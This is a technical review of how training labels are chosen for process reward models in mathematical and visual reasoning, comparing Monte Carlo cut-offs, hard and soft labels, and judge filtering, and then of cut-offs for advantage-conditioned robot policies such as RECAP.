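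In this system, a false positive probably does more harm than a false negative. The robot's policy learns by imitating the attempts labelled successful and ignores the rest, so a false positive gives it a failed movement to copy. A false negative only removes one useful example from a large supply, and the world model can easily replace it.

The cut-off also made the labels less balanced. It accepted only 12 of the 40 attempts, while the direct answers accepted 23, close to the 22 that actually succeeded. Even so, the stricter labels carried more information about the true outcome in this sample (0.11 bits against 0.04), because 83% of the attempts they accepted were real successes, compared with 65% for the direct answers. Forty attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely.

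After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 86.8% of attempts, compared with 75.2% for a policy trained only on real successes. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy on the direct yes-or-no labels, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the cut-off.

### Choosing solutions instead of moving the cut-off

The most detailed evidence on balance comes from PRMs for questions about images. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) labelled the training data by the one-success rule, with 16 continuations per step. They also built VisualProcessBench, a test set of 2,866 solutions in which people marked each of the 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral.

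Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, asked how much of this training data a PRM needs. The version they used contains 565,096 solutions and about 3.17 million labelled steps, of which 3.57% are bad. The average step has a Monte Carlo score of 0.857. They trained two models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to predict the labels, and tested them on VisualProcessBench, leaving out the neutral steps. The scores below are F1 out of 100, pooled over the test set's five sources.

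Much of the data was redundant. InternVL scored 63.34 with a random 5% of the solutions and 65.12 with all of them. Qwen needed more data, scoring 53.54 with a random 5%, 64.44 with a random 25%, and 65.57 with all of them.

The researchers explain the plateau with an upper bound on the PRM's remaining error. One term of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled steps, and the other with the square root of the number of training updates. With more than 3 million labelled steps, the first term is already small. Noisy labels enlarge the second, so making updates cleaner should help more than adding data of the same kind.

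To find out which solutions were most useful, Li and colleagues trained InternVL on three subsets, each a quarter of the data. The first was chosen at random. The second contained the solutions with the lowest average scores. The third favoured mixed solutions, which contain both good and bad steps. Only 7.67% of all solutions are mixed, so the researchers filled the rest of that subset with random ones.

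| Subset | Bad steps | Average score per step | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.61% | 0.859 | 63.37 |
| Low-scoring | 12.57% | 0.601 | 64.18 |
| Mixed | 11.02% | 0.716 | 64.70 |

Both subsets with more bad steps did better than the random one. The mixed subset did best, although it had slightly fewer bad steps than the low-scoring one. The researchers attribute this to the mixed subset's more reliable good labels. In the low-scoring subset, many good labels depend on one or two lucky continuations out of 16.

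But the gap between those two subsets is small. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) trained an ordinary PRM three times with different random seeds, and its overall score on the same test set had a standard deviation of 0.41. Training conditions differed, but this suggests that a gap of half a point could easily be due to chance.

### Why mixed and reliable solutions help

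Li and colleagues support the idea with a simplified model of training, in which an ideal PRM outputs the true probability q that each step is good. For one step, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the training update, is (q − Y)φ, where Y is the label (1 for good, 0 for bad) and φ is the network's numerical representation of the step.

The label is 1 with probability q, which gives a squared error of (1 − q)², and 0 with probability 1 − q, which gives q². The average is q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q), multiplied by the squared length of φ. The factor q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at q = 0.99. The researchers use it to measure how informative a step is. The practice of training on prompts that a learner solves about half the time is based on the same quantity.

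They then suppose that each label flips with probability η. The average squared error becomes

(1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η.

The first term depends on the step, but label errors shrink it. The second is noise and is the same for every step. With η = 0.1, a step at q = 0.5 has a first term of 0.15 and a noise term of 0.1. At q = 0.99, the first term is only 0.006 and the noise term is unchanged, so almost all of the step's update is noise. The formula assumes that good and bad labels flip equally often, which is unlikely when a step needs only one success in 16 to be labelled good, but it shows why the step's uncertainty and the label's reliability both matter.

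The researchers estimate a good label's reliability from k, the number of successful continuations. They treat the label as unreliable if the step's true success rate is below a chosen level, and prove that the probability of this falls as k rises. For example, if the level is 20% and all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, one success in 16 continuations leaves an 88% chance that the true rate is below 20%. With four successes the chance is 24%, and with eight it is 0.3%.

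Their selection rule, the Balanced-Information Score, combines the two ideas for each solution:

BIS = (p(1 − p) + α)R.

Here p is the share of the solution's steps with good labels, and R is the average Monte Carlo score of those steps, or 1 if there are none. The constant α, set to 0.05, keeps solutions with only one kind of label from scoring zero. The calculation uses scores already in the data set, so it needs no further sampling.

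Three of their examples show how the rule works. In the first, a model has to find where a straight line crosses zero. It sets up the equations correctly, but then solves −6 = 2a − 10 as a = 3 instead of 2. The four steps before the mistake score about 0.9, and the six from the mistake onward score 0. So p = 0.4, R = 0.89 and BIS = (0.24 + 0.05) × 0.89 = 0.26.

The second example, a question about a diagram of mineralization, has four good labels out of eight. One of the four good steps has a score of only 1/16, which brings R down to 0.5 and BIS to 0.15. The third example, a geometry question, has six good labels out of nine, but all six good steps have scores of 1/16, and several contain plain errors. Despite the mix of labels, its BIS is only 0.017, lower than the 0.05 for a solution whose steps all succeed every time.

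Li and colleagues ranked the solutions within each of the data set's 38 sources and kept the highest-ranked ones. InternVL scored 65.46 with the top 10% of the data, slightly above its 65.12 with all the data and well above its 62.86 with a random 10%. Qwen scored 64.63 with the top 10% and 65.53 with the top 25%, nearly matching its 65.57 with all the data.

Both parts of the score seem necessary. When the researchers selected a quarter of the data by reliability (R) alone, InternVL scored 62.75, lower than with a random quarter. Selecting this way mostly favours solutions in which every step is good, and these give a PRM few errors to learn from.

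The selected data also helped when InternVL's PRM chose among 16 finished solutions to each problem. On MM-K12, a set of school-level questions, it picked a correct solution 41.0% of the time after training on the selected 25% of the data, 39.4% after training on a random 25%, and 39.0% after training on all of it. The selected data also gave the best result on the three other test sets. The researchers did not use the PRMs to reward a learner.

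### Why the least balanced labels won

Li and colleagues also tested soft labels and tried raising the cut-off on the full data set. Raising the cut-off makes the labels more balanced, since it changes some steps from good to bad and none from bad to good.

| Labels | Successes needed out of 16 | InternVL F1 | Qwen F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 0 | 1 | 65.12 | 65.57 |
| Cut-off 1/16 | 2 | 64.26 | 65.27 |
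| Cut-off 2/16 | 3 | 63.02 | 62.72 |
| Soft | none | 61.54 | 62.23 |

The least balanced hard labels gave the best result for both models. The first increase in the cut-off made a difference small enough to be chance, but after the second, each model scored more than 2 points lower than with a cut-off of 0. *VisualPRM* had already reported that a higher cut-off hurt performance, and the Qwen team found the same when it tested a range of cut-offs on written mathematics.

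According to the researchers, low-scoring steps are a mix of faulty steps that a continuation happened to rescue and sound steps on hard problems. A higher cut-off removes good labels from both kinds.

If the completing model succeeds 10% of the time from a sound step, that step gets a bad label 19% of the time with a cut-off of 0, 51% with a cut-off of 1/16, and 79% with a cut-off of 2/16. A faulty step with the same success rate gets bad labels at the same rates, so raising the cut-off increases the chance of labelling the faulty step correctly and the chance of mislabelling the sound one by the same amount.

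Bad labels are so rare in this data set that a few wrong ones can do a lot of harm. Of 1,000 steps, about 36 have no successes and get a bad label at a cut-off of 0. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 more have exactly one success and that 20 of those are sound. Raising the cut-off to 1/16 adds 10 correct bad labels and 20 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the bad labels are on sound steps. The PRM learns to treat difficulty as a sign of error, which is a mistake when judged against the human labels in the test set.

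This also explains why the mixed subset helped even though it too contained more bad steps. Li and colleagues got those extra steps by choosing different solutions and left every label unchanged, whereas raising the cut-off produced more bad labels by changing what counted as bad.

Soft labels suffer more from the same weakness, because every target depends on the completing model's ability as well as the step's correctness. The researchers also blame sampling noise, since 16 continuations give only a rough estimate of the success rate and the PRM learns to reproduce the random errors in that estimate. The cut-off used in testing is unlikely to explain the poor result, because they chose it separately for each trained model to maximize F1 on held-out data.

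## Choosing the cut-off for steps of written reasoning

Researchers studying written mathematics often sample eight continuations per step, and the cut-off is how many of the eight must reach the right answer for the step to be labelled good. The usual cut-off is one. A stricter cut-off of five, a majority, mislabels far more sound steps as bad.

Suppose the completing model succeeds 5% of the time after a faulty step, and 30% of the time after a sound step on a hard problem. The table gives each step's chance of being labelled good.

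| Successes needed out of 8 | Faulty step (5%) | Sound step (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 94% |
| 2 | 6% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 5 | less than 0.01% | 6% |

The one-success rule labels 34% of faulty steps as good, but only 6% of sound steps as bad. The five-success rule almost eliminates false positives, but it labels 94% of sound steps as bad.

The better rule also depends on how common sound steps are. If half the steps are sound, requiring two successes gives the fewest wrong labels, about 16%, compared with 20% for requiring one. If 90% are sound, the one-success rule mislabels 9% of all steps and the two-success rule 24%. Most solutions contain far more sound steps than faulty ones, which favours the one-success rule.

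False negatives also add up over a solution. Suppose all ten steps of a sound solution have a 30% success rate. The one-success rule gives at least one step a bad label 45% of the time. The five-success rule gives the first step a bad label 94% of the time, and many designers discard everything after the first bad label.

No cut-off can separate the faulty step from the sound one if a stronger completing model repairs the faulty step 30% of the time, because both steps then get the same labels.

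### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested both the cut-off and the source of the labels. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Alibaba's Qwen language models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, write six to eight solutions to each. They split the solutions into steps at blank lines and sampled eight continuations from each step. If none of the eight reached the known answer, they dropped all later steps.

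They then trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from three sources. The Monte Carlo labels followed the one-success rule. For the judge labels, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each step of the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K.

The researchers tested each PRM in two ways. ProcessBench measures how well a PRM finds the first error in a solution. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM scored eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring one had the right answer. They averaged the best-of-8 results over seven sets of problems.

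| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with the least data. The ranking of the last three rows reverses on best-of-8, where the PRM picks one of eight answers. But their best-of-8 scores differ by only 1 point, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of these PRMs. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger.

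The Monte Carlo labels were weak mainly on hard problems. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels had the highest F1, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's labels. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it scored 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels and 36.1 for the judge's. There it found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions, and it wrongly reported an error in 46% of flawless ones, compared with 5% for the judge-trained PRM.

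So many false alarms on hard problems suggest that the PRM had learned to treat difficulty as a sign of error. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data had the opposite bias. It passed 95% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but found only 4% of the errors. Whether a PRM flags too many errors or too few therefore depends on the data as well as the labelling method.

### Why better error-finders picked fewer right answers

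Zhang and colleagues had people check a sample of solutions with right answers. Many contained errors, and errors were more common on harder problems. A PRM that correctly gives such a solution a low score can do worse in the best-of-8 test, which scores only the final answer.

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels found the error in 38% of them, averaged over the four problem sets, while the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found it in 4%. In four of the PRMs that the researchers examined from other groups, the lowest score in a solution fell on the final step more than 40% of the time, which suggests that these PRMs relied heavily on the final answer.

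How researchers combine the step scores also affects the result. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores is a reasonable way to rate the whole solution. But a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates the chance of eventual success, so each score already takes the remaining steps into account. If the scores rise from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 over the course of a solution to a hard problem, their product is only 0.12, even though the last score is perfect.

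In line with this, the last score alone worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on judge or human labels. The best-of-8 figures in the table use the product, so they may understate how well the Monte Carlo PRMs pick answers.

### Consensus filtering and the search for a cut-off

Zhang and colleagues next combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on those solutions found errors much better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

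The filter probably works because the two methods fail for different reasons. A Monte Carlo label can be wrong because a continuation repaired a mistake, but a judge that reads the step may still notice the mistake. Monte Carlo labelling can in turn catch a subtle error that the judge overlooks, if the error causes all eight continuations to fail.

Filtering also changed the comparison between hard and soft labels. In an early trial without filtering, PRMs trained on either kind scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. The researchers then built a larger set of 3 million examples, which the filter reduced to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels again performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels performed substantially better on both tests after it.

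Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a fractional label adds noise. If three of eight continuations from a correct step succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Training on the soft label pushes the PRM's score for that correct step toward 0.375.

Before filtering, some steps with three successes are faulty steps that the continuations repaired, and a low target is useful for those. The filter removes many of these, so the low target then applies mostly to sound steps. This may be why hard labels did better only after filtering. Zhang and colleagues say that noise in the unfiltered data had masked the difference.

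They also point out that eight continuations give a rough estimate. If four succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 22% to 78%. With 16 successes out of 32, the range is still 34% to 66%. Soft labels carry this uncertainty into training, while a hard label with a cut-off of 0 is the same for three successes as for five.

To find the best cut-off, the researchers trained PRMs on the 3 million unfiltered examples with cut-offs from 1/8 to 7/8. Performance on both tests fell as the cut-off rose. They therefore recommend labelling a step bad only when all eight continuations fail, which is a cut-off of 0.

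The opening example helps explain this. Requiring two successes instead of one lowers the share of faulty steps labeled good by 28 percentage points, but it also lowers the share of sound steps labeled good by 20 points. Sound steps are much more common, so the second change affects more labels. However, Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on unfiltered data, and they used the PRMs to find errors and pick answers, not to reward a learner.

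Their final PRMs use hard labels, a cut-off of 0 and the consensus filter. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3. Both beat the language model that had served as judge in filtering their training data, which scored 61.2 when the researchers tested it directly. The 7-billion-parameter version also scored 67.6% in the best-of-8 test and was the only PRM of its size in the comparison to beat the majority vote.

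### A cut-off on relative progress

A cut-off of 0 still gives good labels to many wrong steps. *GenPRM* (2025) responds by comparing the success rate after a step with the rate before it:

P_t = success rate after step t / success rate before step t.

A step gets a good label if the success rate after it, divided by the success rate before it, is high enough. Suppose a faulty step lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.3. A cut-off of 0 on the success rate almost always labels the step good, while a cut-off of 0.8 on the ratio labels it bad, because 0.3/0.9 is only 0.33. A sound step that leaves the success rate on a hard problem at 0.3 has a ratio of 1 and gets a good label. The ratio therefore corrects for the difficulty of the problem, which a higher cut-off on the success rate can't do.

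But the ratio combines the errors of two estimates. If the true success rate is 0.5 both before and after a step, and each estimate uses eight continuations, the measured ratio falls below 0.8 about 31% of the time. Many harmless steps would then get bad labels by chance.

### Results that favour soft labels

Other researchers have had better results with soft labels. *MM-PRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for math problems with images, argues that a sound step on a complicated problem may have a low success rate, so a hard label can misrepresent it. This is a good argument against a high cut-off but a weaker one against a cut-off of 0. At that cut-off, a sound step with a 30% success rate gets a good hard label 94% of the time, while its soft label averages only 0.3.

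*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reports a larger advantage for soft labels. It introduced OmegaPRM, which stores sampled continuations in a tree and reuses them when searching for the first error in a solution. The search prioritizes continuations that reached a wrong answer from a position with a high success rate, because these probably contain a mistake the model could have avoided. The researchers collected 1.5 million step labels from 12,000 competition problems, using eight continuations for each estimate.

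They trained three PRMs and tested how accurately each could tell right steps from wrong ones. The PRM trained on soft labels was 70.1% accurate, the one trained on hard labels was 63.3% accurate, and the one trained to prefer the better of several alternative next steps was 64.2% accurate. They used soft labels for their main results, although their search for errors treats one success as proof that the solution is correct so far.

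The test set was small, so chance could account for some of the gap. With 200 steps, for example, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The researchers had also removed problems that were too easy or too hard for their model. On the remaining problems, a low success rate probably came from a mistake more often than from the problem's difficulty, which would make soft labels more informative.

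Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, try to estimate success rates more accurately. Their adaptive Monte Carlo search samples 6 continuations from a step, then adds more, up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. In their data, it used an average of 20 continuations for steps with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6, and about 7 for steps below 0.2 or above 0.8. They trained their PRM on soft labels to keep information about uncertainty.

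This way of distributing continuations suits soft labels, or a cut-off near 0.5, much better than a cut-off of 0. With a cut-off of 0, the uncertain labels belong to steps that rarely succeed, and these steps get the fewest continuations. A step with a 5% success rate has a 70% chance of no successes in seven attempts.

Ma and colleagues also used their PRM to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 61.6% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition questions, compared with 55.6% when the rewards came from Zhang and colleagues' PRM. On a Hungarian mathematics exam, the figures were 53.1% and 46.9%, or 17 and 15 right answers out of 32.

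These gains are weak evidence for soft labels. Ma and colleagues did not train a PRM on hard labels from the same continuations, and they list MATH500 as a source of their training problems. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same Qwen model, without this training, scored 83.6% on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes. Either the two groups tested the model very differently, or the reinforcement learning made it worse.

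Chen and colleagues compared hard and soft labels more directly. Their network gives separate scores for correctness and for the chance of success. They trained the success score on hard labels in one version and soft labels in another, with eight continuations per step. The soft-label version picked more right answers in all eight comparisons, which covered two language models, two test sets and two numbers of candidate solutions. Its advantage was only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

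### Judging correctness or predicting success

Much of the disagreement can be explained by what a PRM learns from each kind of label. A PRM trained on many labels learns to predict their average. If a step's true success rate is p, its soft label averages p, while its hard label, with a cut-off of 0 and eight continuations, averages 1 − (1 − p)^8.

| True success rate | Average soft label | Average hard label |
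|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.90 | more than 0.999 |

Hard labels separate steps that almost never lead to success from all others. This is useful for judging correctness, because sound steps get labels near 1 on both easy and hard problems. It is less useful for predicting success, because a step with a 60% chance of success gets nearly the same label as one with a 90% chance.

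Sampling more continuations makes a soft label more precise, but it still doesn't measure whether the step is correct. A correct step with a 30% success rate would have a soft label of 0.3 even after a million continuations.

The next table brings together the direct comparisons on written mathematics.

| Comparison | Continuations | Filtering | Test | Better labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | none | finding errors | no clear difference |
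| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | judge must agree | finding errors | hard |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | none | picking answers | soft, by less than 1 point |
| OmegaPRM | 8 | very easy and very hard problems removed | finding errors | soft, by 7 points |

The first three rows fit the distinction between correctness and success reasonably well. OmegaPRM does not. It used eight continuations and tested correctness, yet soft labels performed clearly better. Its selection of problems may explain the difference, but no one has repeated the Qwen team's experiments with that selection. For now, the evidence on detecting errors favours hard labels with a cut-off of 0, combined with a judge to remove false positives. The evidence on predicting success slightly favours soft labels.

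### Softening only the labels near an error

Ding and colleagues propose a mixture of hard and soft labels that needs no separate judge. They first studied where Monte Carlo labels are wrong, using four completing models and the 3,400 human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench. For each problem, they measured how often the completing model solved it from the beginning, and they call this rate the model's self-confidence.

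When self-confidence was low, the labels often marked the first error too early, because the model failed even after sound steps. When self-confidence was high, the labels were more accurate overall, and their remaining mistakes tended to put the first error slightly too late, because the model could still repair the solution for a step or two after the error.

The SCAN labelling method therefore uses only problems with high self-confidence. It accepts solutions with right answers as correct without checking their steps, which saves 80 continuations for a ten-step solution. For solutions with wrong answers, it samples eight continuations per step to find the first step from which none reaches the right answer. That step and the two before it get soft labels, while earlier steps get hard labels.

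The soft labels also include a correction for the completing model's ability:

label = min(success rate after the step / self-confidence, 1).

Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time, and the success rates after the five steps of a failed solution are 6/8, 7/8, 4/8, 2/8 and 0. SCAN gives the first two steps a label of 1. The last three get 0.5/0.8 = 0.63, 0.25/0.8 = 0.31 and 0. If the real error is in step four, an ordinary hard label would mark that step as good, while SCAN gives it only 0.31.

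The correction also helps sound steps on harder problems. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, a sound step that leaves the rate at 60% gets a label of 1. The correction resembles *GenPRM*'s ratio, but SCAN divides by the success rate at the start of the problem. Ding and colleagues estimate that rate from 64 or 128 attempts, so it is much less noisy than a rate based on eight attempts.

A PRM trained on 101,000 examples from a completing model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the 56.5 for one trained on human labels. Adding examples from two other models brought the total to 197,000 and the score to 59.1. The researchers estimated that the method needed only 6% of the computation of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling.

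The choice of two steps mattered, since using either hard labels or soft labels for every step gave worse results. Without correction for noise, the PRM soon began to fit the errors in its labels. Both the softened labels and the correction for ability improved the results.

SCAN and human labels led to different mistakes, however. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the smaller SCAN set found the first error in 42% of flawed solutions, compared with 30% for the PRM trained on human labels. But it passed only 53% of the flawless solutions, while the human-label PRM passed 86%. Used as a reward, the SCAN PRM would penalise nearly half of the sound solutions to these hard problems. Zhang and colleagues' PRM, which had the help of a much larger judge, found errors more often than either and passed 83% of the flawless solutions.

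### Learning how far to trust a count

In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train their model, BetaPRM, on the number of successes. Ordinary soft-label training turns 8 successes in 16 continuations into a target of exactly 0.5, although another 16 might give 6 or 11. BetaPRM predicts a range of plausible success rates, and training rewards it for assigning high probability to the observed count.

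BetaPRM predicts two numbers for each step. The mean, μ, is the predicted success rate and serves as the usual PRM score. The concentration, κ, measures how tightly the plausible rates cluster around μ. They define a beta distribution with parameters μκ and (1 − μ)κ, which describes the uncertainty about the success rate. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability this distribution gives to the observed number of successes.

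High confidence, meaning a large κ, reduces the penalty when the prediction is accurate and increases it when the prediction is far off. When μ is 0.5 and κ is very large, the PRM treats the success rate as almost exactly 50%. It gives 8 successes out of 16 a probability of 0.196 and 2 successes a probability of 0.0018, so the penalties are 1.6 and 6.3. If κ is 2 instead, the PRM treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Each count from 0 to 16 has a probability of 1/17, so the penalty is 2.8 for either result.

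The binomial formula already allows for chance variation among the 16 continuations, so the concentration κ mainly reflects how well BetaPRM can predict the underlying success rate from the text. A second penalty lowers κ when μ differs from the observed fraction. This penalty is not allowed to change μ itself, because that would bring back ordinary soft-label training.

They trained four models on image questions and used each to choose among 16 solutions. To rate a solution, they averaged the values of μ and subtracted a penalty for steps with high uncertainty. Average accuracy over four test sets was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with PRMs trained on ordinary soft labels. Both the training method and the selection rule changed, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the new training penalty alone.

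The uncertainty estimates can also reduce the number of tokens needed for sampling. The researchers generated solutions in batches and stopped when a low estimate of the best solution's score exceeded high estimates for all the others. If no solution was clearly ahead, they took a strong competitor, cut it off at a doubtful step, and sampled new continuations from there. On two models, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy was higher on all four test sets. A version that used an ordinary PRM and estimated uncertainty from its score alone was less accurate.

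BetaPRM was not much better than ordinary soft labels at finding wrong steps. The difference in F1 score on VisualProcessBench ranged from −0.6 to +1.2 points. With InternVL2.5-8B it scored 60.97, against 61.54 for soft labels, and with Qwen2.5-VL-7B it scored 62.91, against 62.23.

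## Choosing the cut-off for robot actions

For written mathematics, the evidence favours the loosest cut-off, which marks a step as bad only when every continuation fails. Robots trained by advantage conditioning need a different rule, because the label is an input to the policy and operators always ask for positive actions. The cut-off therefore determines which recorded movements the robot will try to repeat. Designers usually decide what fraction of actions should count as positive, then set the cut-off at the score that gives that fraction.

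### How RECAP labels a robot's actions

Amin and colleagues call their method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". They first train the policy and the value function on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, covering many tasks and robots. To prepare for one task, such as making espresso, they fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of that task and mark every action as positive. The robot then practises in cycles:

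1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. The researchers retrain the value function, which predicts how many steps remain, on all the data for the task so far.
3. They calculate each action's advantage over the next 50 steps, which is about one second of movement.
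4. An action gets a positive label if its advantage is above the cut-off. Human corrections always get a positive label.
5. They fine-tune the policy on all the data, with each action's label as an extra text input. They leave the label out of 30% of the examples, so the policy also learns how the robot behaves without one.

The advantage in the third step is

A_t = (r_t + … + r_(t+49)) + V(o_(t+50)) − V(o_t),

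where o_t is what the robot observes at step t. This is the same calculation as in the earlier shirt-folding example, but over 50 steps instead of ten.

In pre-training, the researchers instead add up the rewards from step t to the end of the attempt and subtract V(o_t). This needs only one prediction per example, but the result is noisier because it depends on everything that happens later in the attempt.

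The rule for human corrections assumes that experts always act well. Amin and colleagues note that experts can't guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. A slow correction still gets a positive label, so the policy may learn to act slowly too.

### Results on laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues found that practice more than doubled the successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the espresso and varied laundry tasks, compared with the policy fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

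The robots practised on T-shirts and shorts without human corrections. Two cycles of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. Box assembly needed more data, with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with human corrections in each cycle. Successes per hour fell after the first cycle, then reached twice the starting level after the second.

The researchers also tried to stop the robot from making one specific mistake, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two cycles of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

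Two other training methods, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, produced far fewer successes per hour on T-shirts and shorts with the same data. This supports advantage conditioning as a way to use the data, but it doesn't show that the researchers chose the best cut-off, because they did not report results for other cut-offs.

### What a higher cut-off gains and loses

In pre-training, Amin and colleagues set the cut-off for each task so that about 30% of the demonstration data was labelled positive. In fine-tuning, they usually labelled about 40% of the robot's latest attempts positive. For T-shirts and shorts they used only 10%, because the demonstrations had produced a policy that was reliable but slow. These figures come from the paper's appendix, but the main text describes the pre-training cut-off as the 30th percentile of predicted values, which readers could take to mean that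 70% of the data is positive.

To see the effect of a higher cut-off, suppose a robot can grasp a sleeve in three ways, and the advantage of each is the number of seconds it saves.

| Grasp | Share of recorded grasps | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Quick | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The average advantage is 0, so a policy that copies everything saves no time. With a cut-off of 0, the ordinary and quick grasps are labelled positive. They make up 40% of the data, and three quarters of them are ordinary, so a policy that copies only these grasps has an average advantage of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.75. With a cut-off of 1, only the quick grasp is labelled positive. The average rises to 1.5, but the policy has to learn from only 10% of the data.

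If the labels were exact and data were unlimited, a higher cut-off would always give a better average. But with 1,000 recorded grasps, the higher cut-off leaves 100 positive examples instead of 400, and those 100 may not cover every position and fabric the robot will encounter. The choice also depends on how harmful it is to copy a bad movement compared with losing a good one.

A high cut-off can leave whole stages of a task without positive examples. Suppose half of the actions reach for an object, with advantages spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the other half insert a plug, with advantages spread evenly between −10 and 10. Labelling the top 30% of all actions positive includes 14% of the reaching actions and 46% of the insertion actions. Labelling only the top 10% raises the cut-off to 6, so no reaching action qualifies. When an operator asks for positive actions, the policy would then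 have to generalise from insertion to reaching.

### A fixed cut-off with stronger guidance

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion guidance is a controllable policy improvement operator*, kept the cut-off at 0 and adjusted the policy at run time instead. Their method uses classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that exaggerates the difference between a model's outputs with and without a label. As Amin and colleagues describe it, the guided policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

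π(a) × [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^β,

where β is the strength of the guidance. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to π(a) × p^β, where p is how often action a gets a positive label. The ordinary positive policy has β = 1.

Suppose the labels are imperfect, and the slow grasp gets a positive label 10% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the quick one 90%. Stronger guidance then moves the policy toward the quick grasp.

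| Strength β | Slow | Ordinary | Quick | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 55% | 27% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 3% | 55% | 42% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 47% | 53% | 1.02 |

With perfect labels and a cut-off of 0, the ordinary and quick grasps would both be labelled positive every time. Then p^β equals 1 for both at any guidance strength β, so guidance can't favour the quick grasp unless the cut-off is raised.

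An operator can change the guidance strength, β, without retraining the policy, whereas changing the cut-off requires new labels and more training. However, Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance could push movements to the edge of what the policy had learned and make them too aggressive. They relied mainly on the cut-off and added moderate guidance, with β between 1.5 and 2.5, where it helped.

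### What a percentile fixes

Labelling the top 30% of actions as positive sets the cut-off at the 70th percentile of the advantages. Researchers often use this rule when they adapt RECAP, although Amin and colleagues chose 30% for human demonstrations and usually 40% for the robot's own attempts.

A percentile cut-off is convenient because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. An advantage of 20 steps may be large when plugging in a cable and small when assembling a box, but the top 30% is the same share of the actions in either task.

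The same share of actions counts as positive even if all the data are poor. If a robot drops the cup in every one of 100 attempts, a 40% rule still labels 40% of its actions positive. Some of those labels may be useful, since the robot may have reached for the cup correctly before dropping it. But if most of the advantages are negative, the cut-off falls below zero, and the rule labels some actions positive even though they made things worse.

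The cut-off also changes as the robot improves. Suppose its times for folding a sleeve are spread evenly between 5 and 15 seconds. The fastest 30% take less than 8 seconds, so a 7-second fold is labelled positive. After training, the times range from 4 to 9 seconds and the cut-off falls to 5.5 seconds, so the same 7-second fold is labelled negative. This keeps the label useful for further improvement, but "positive" can describe different behaviour in different cycles.

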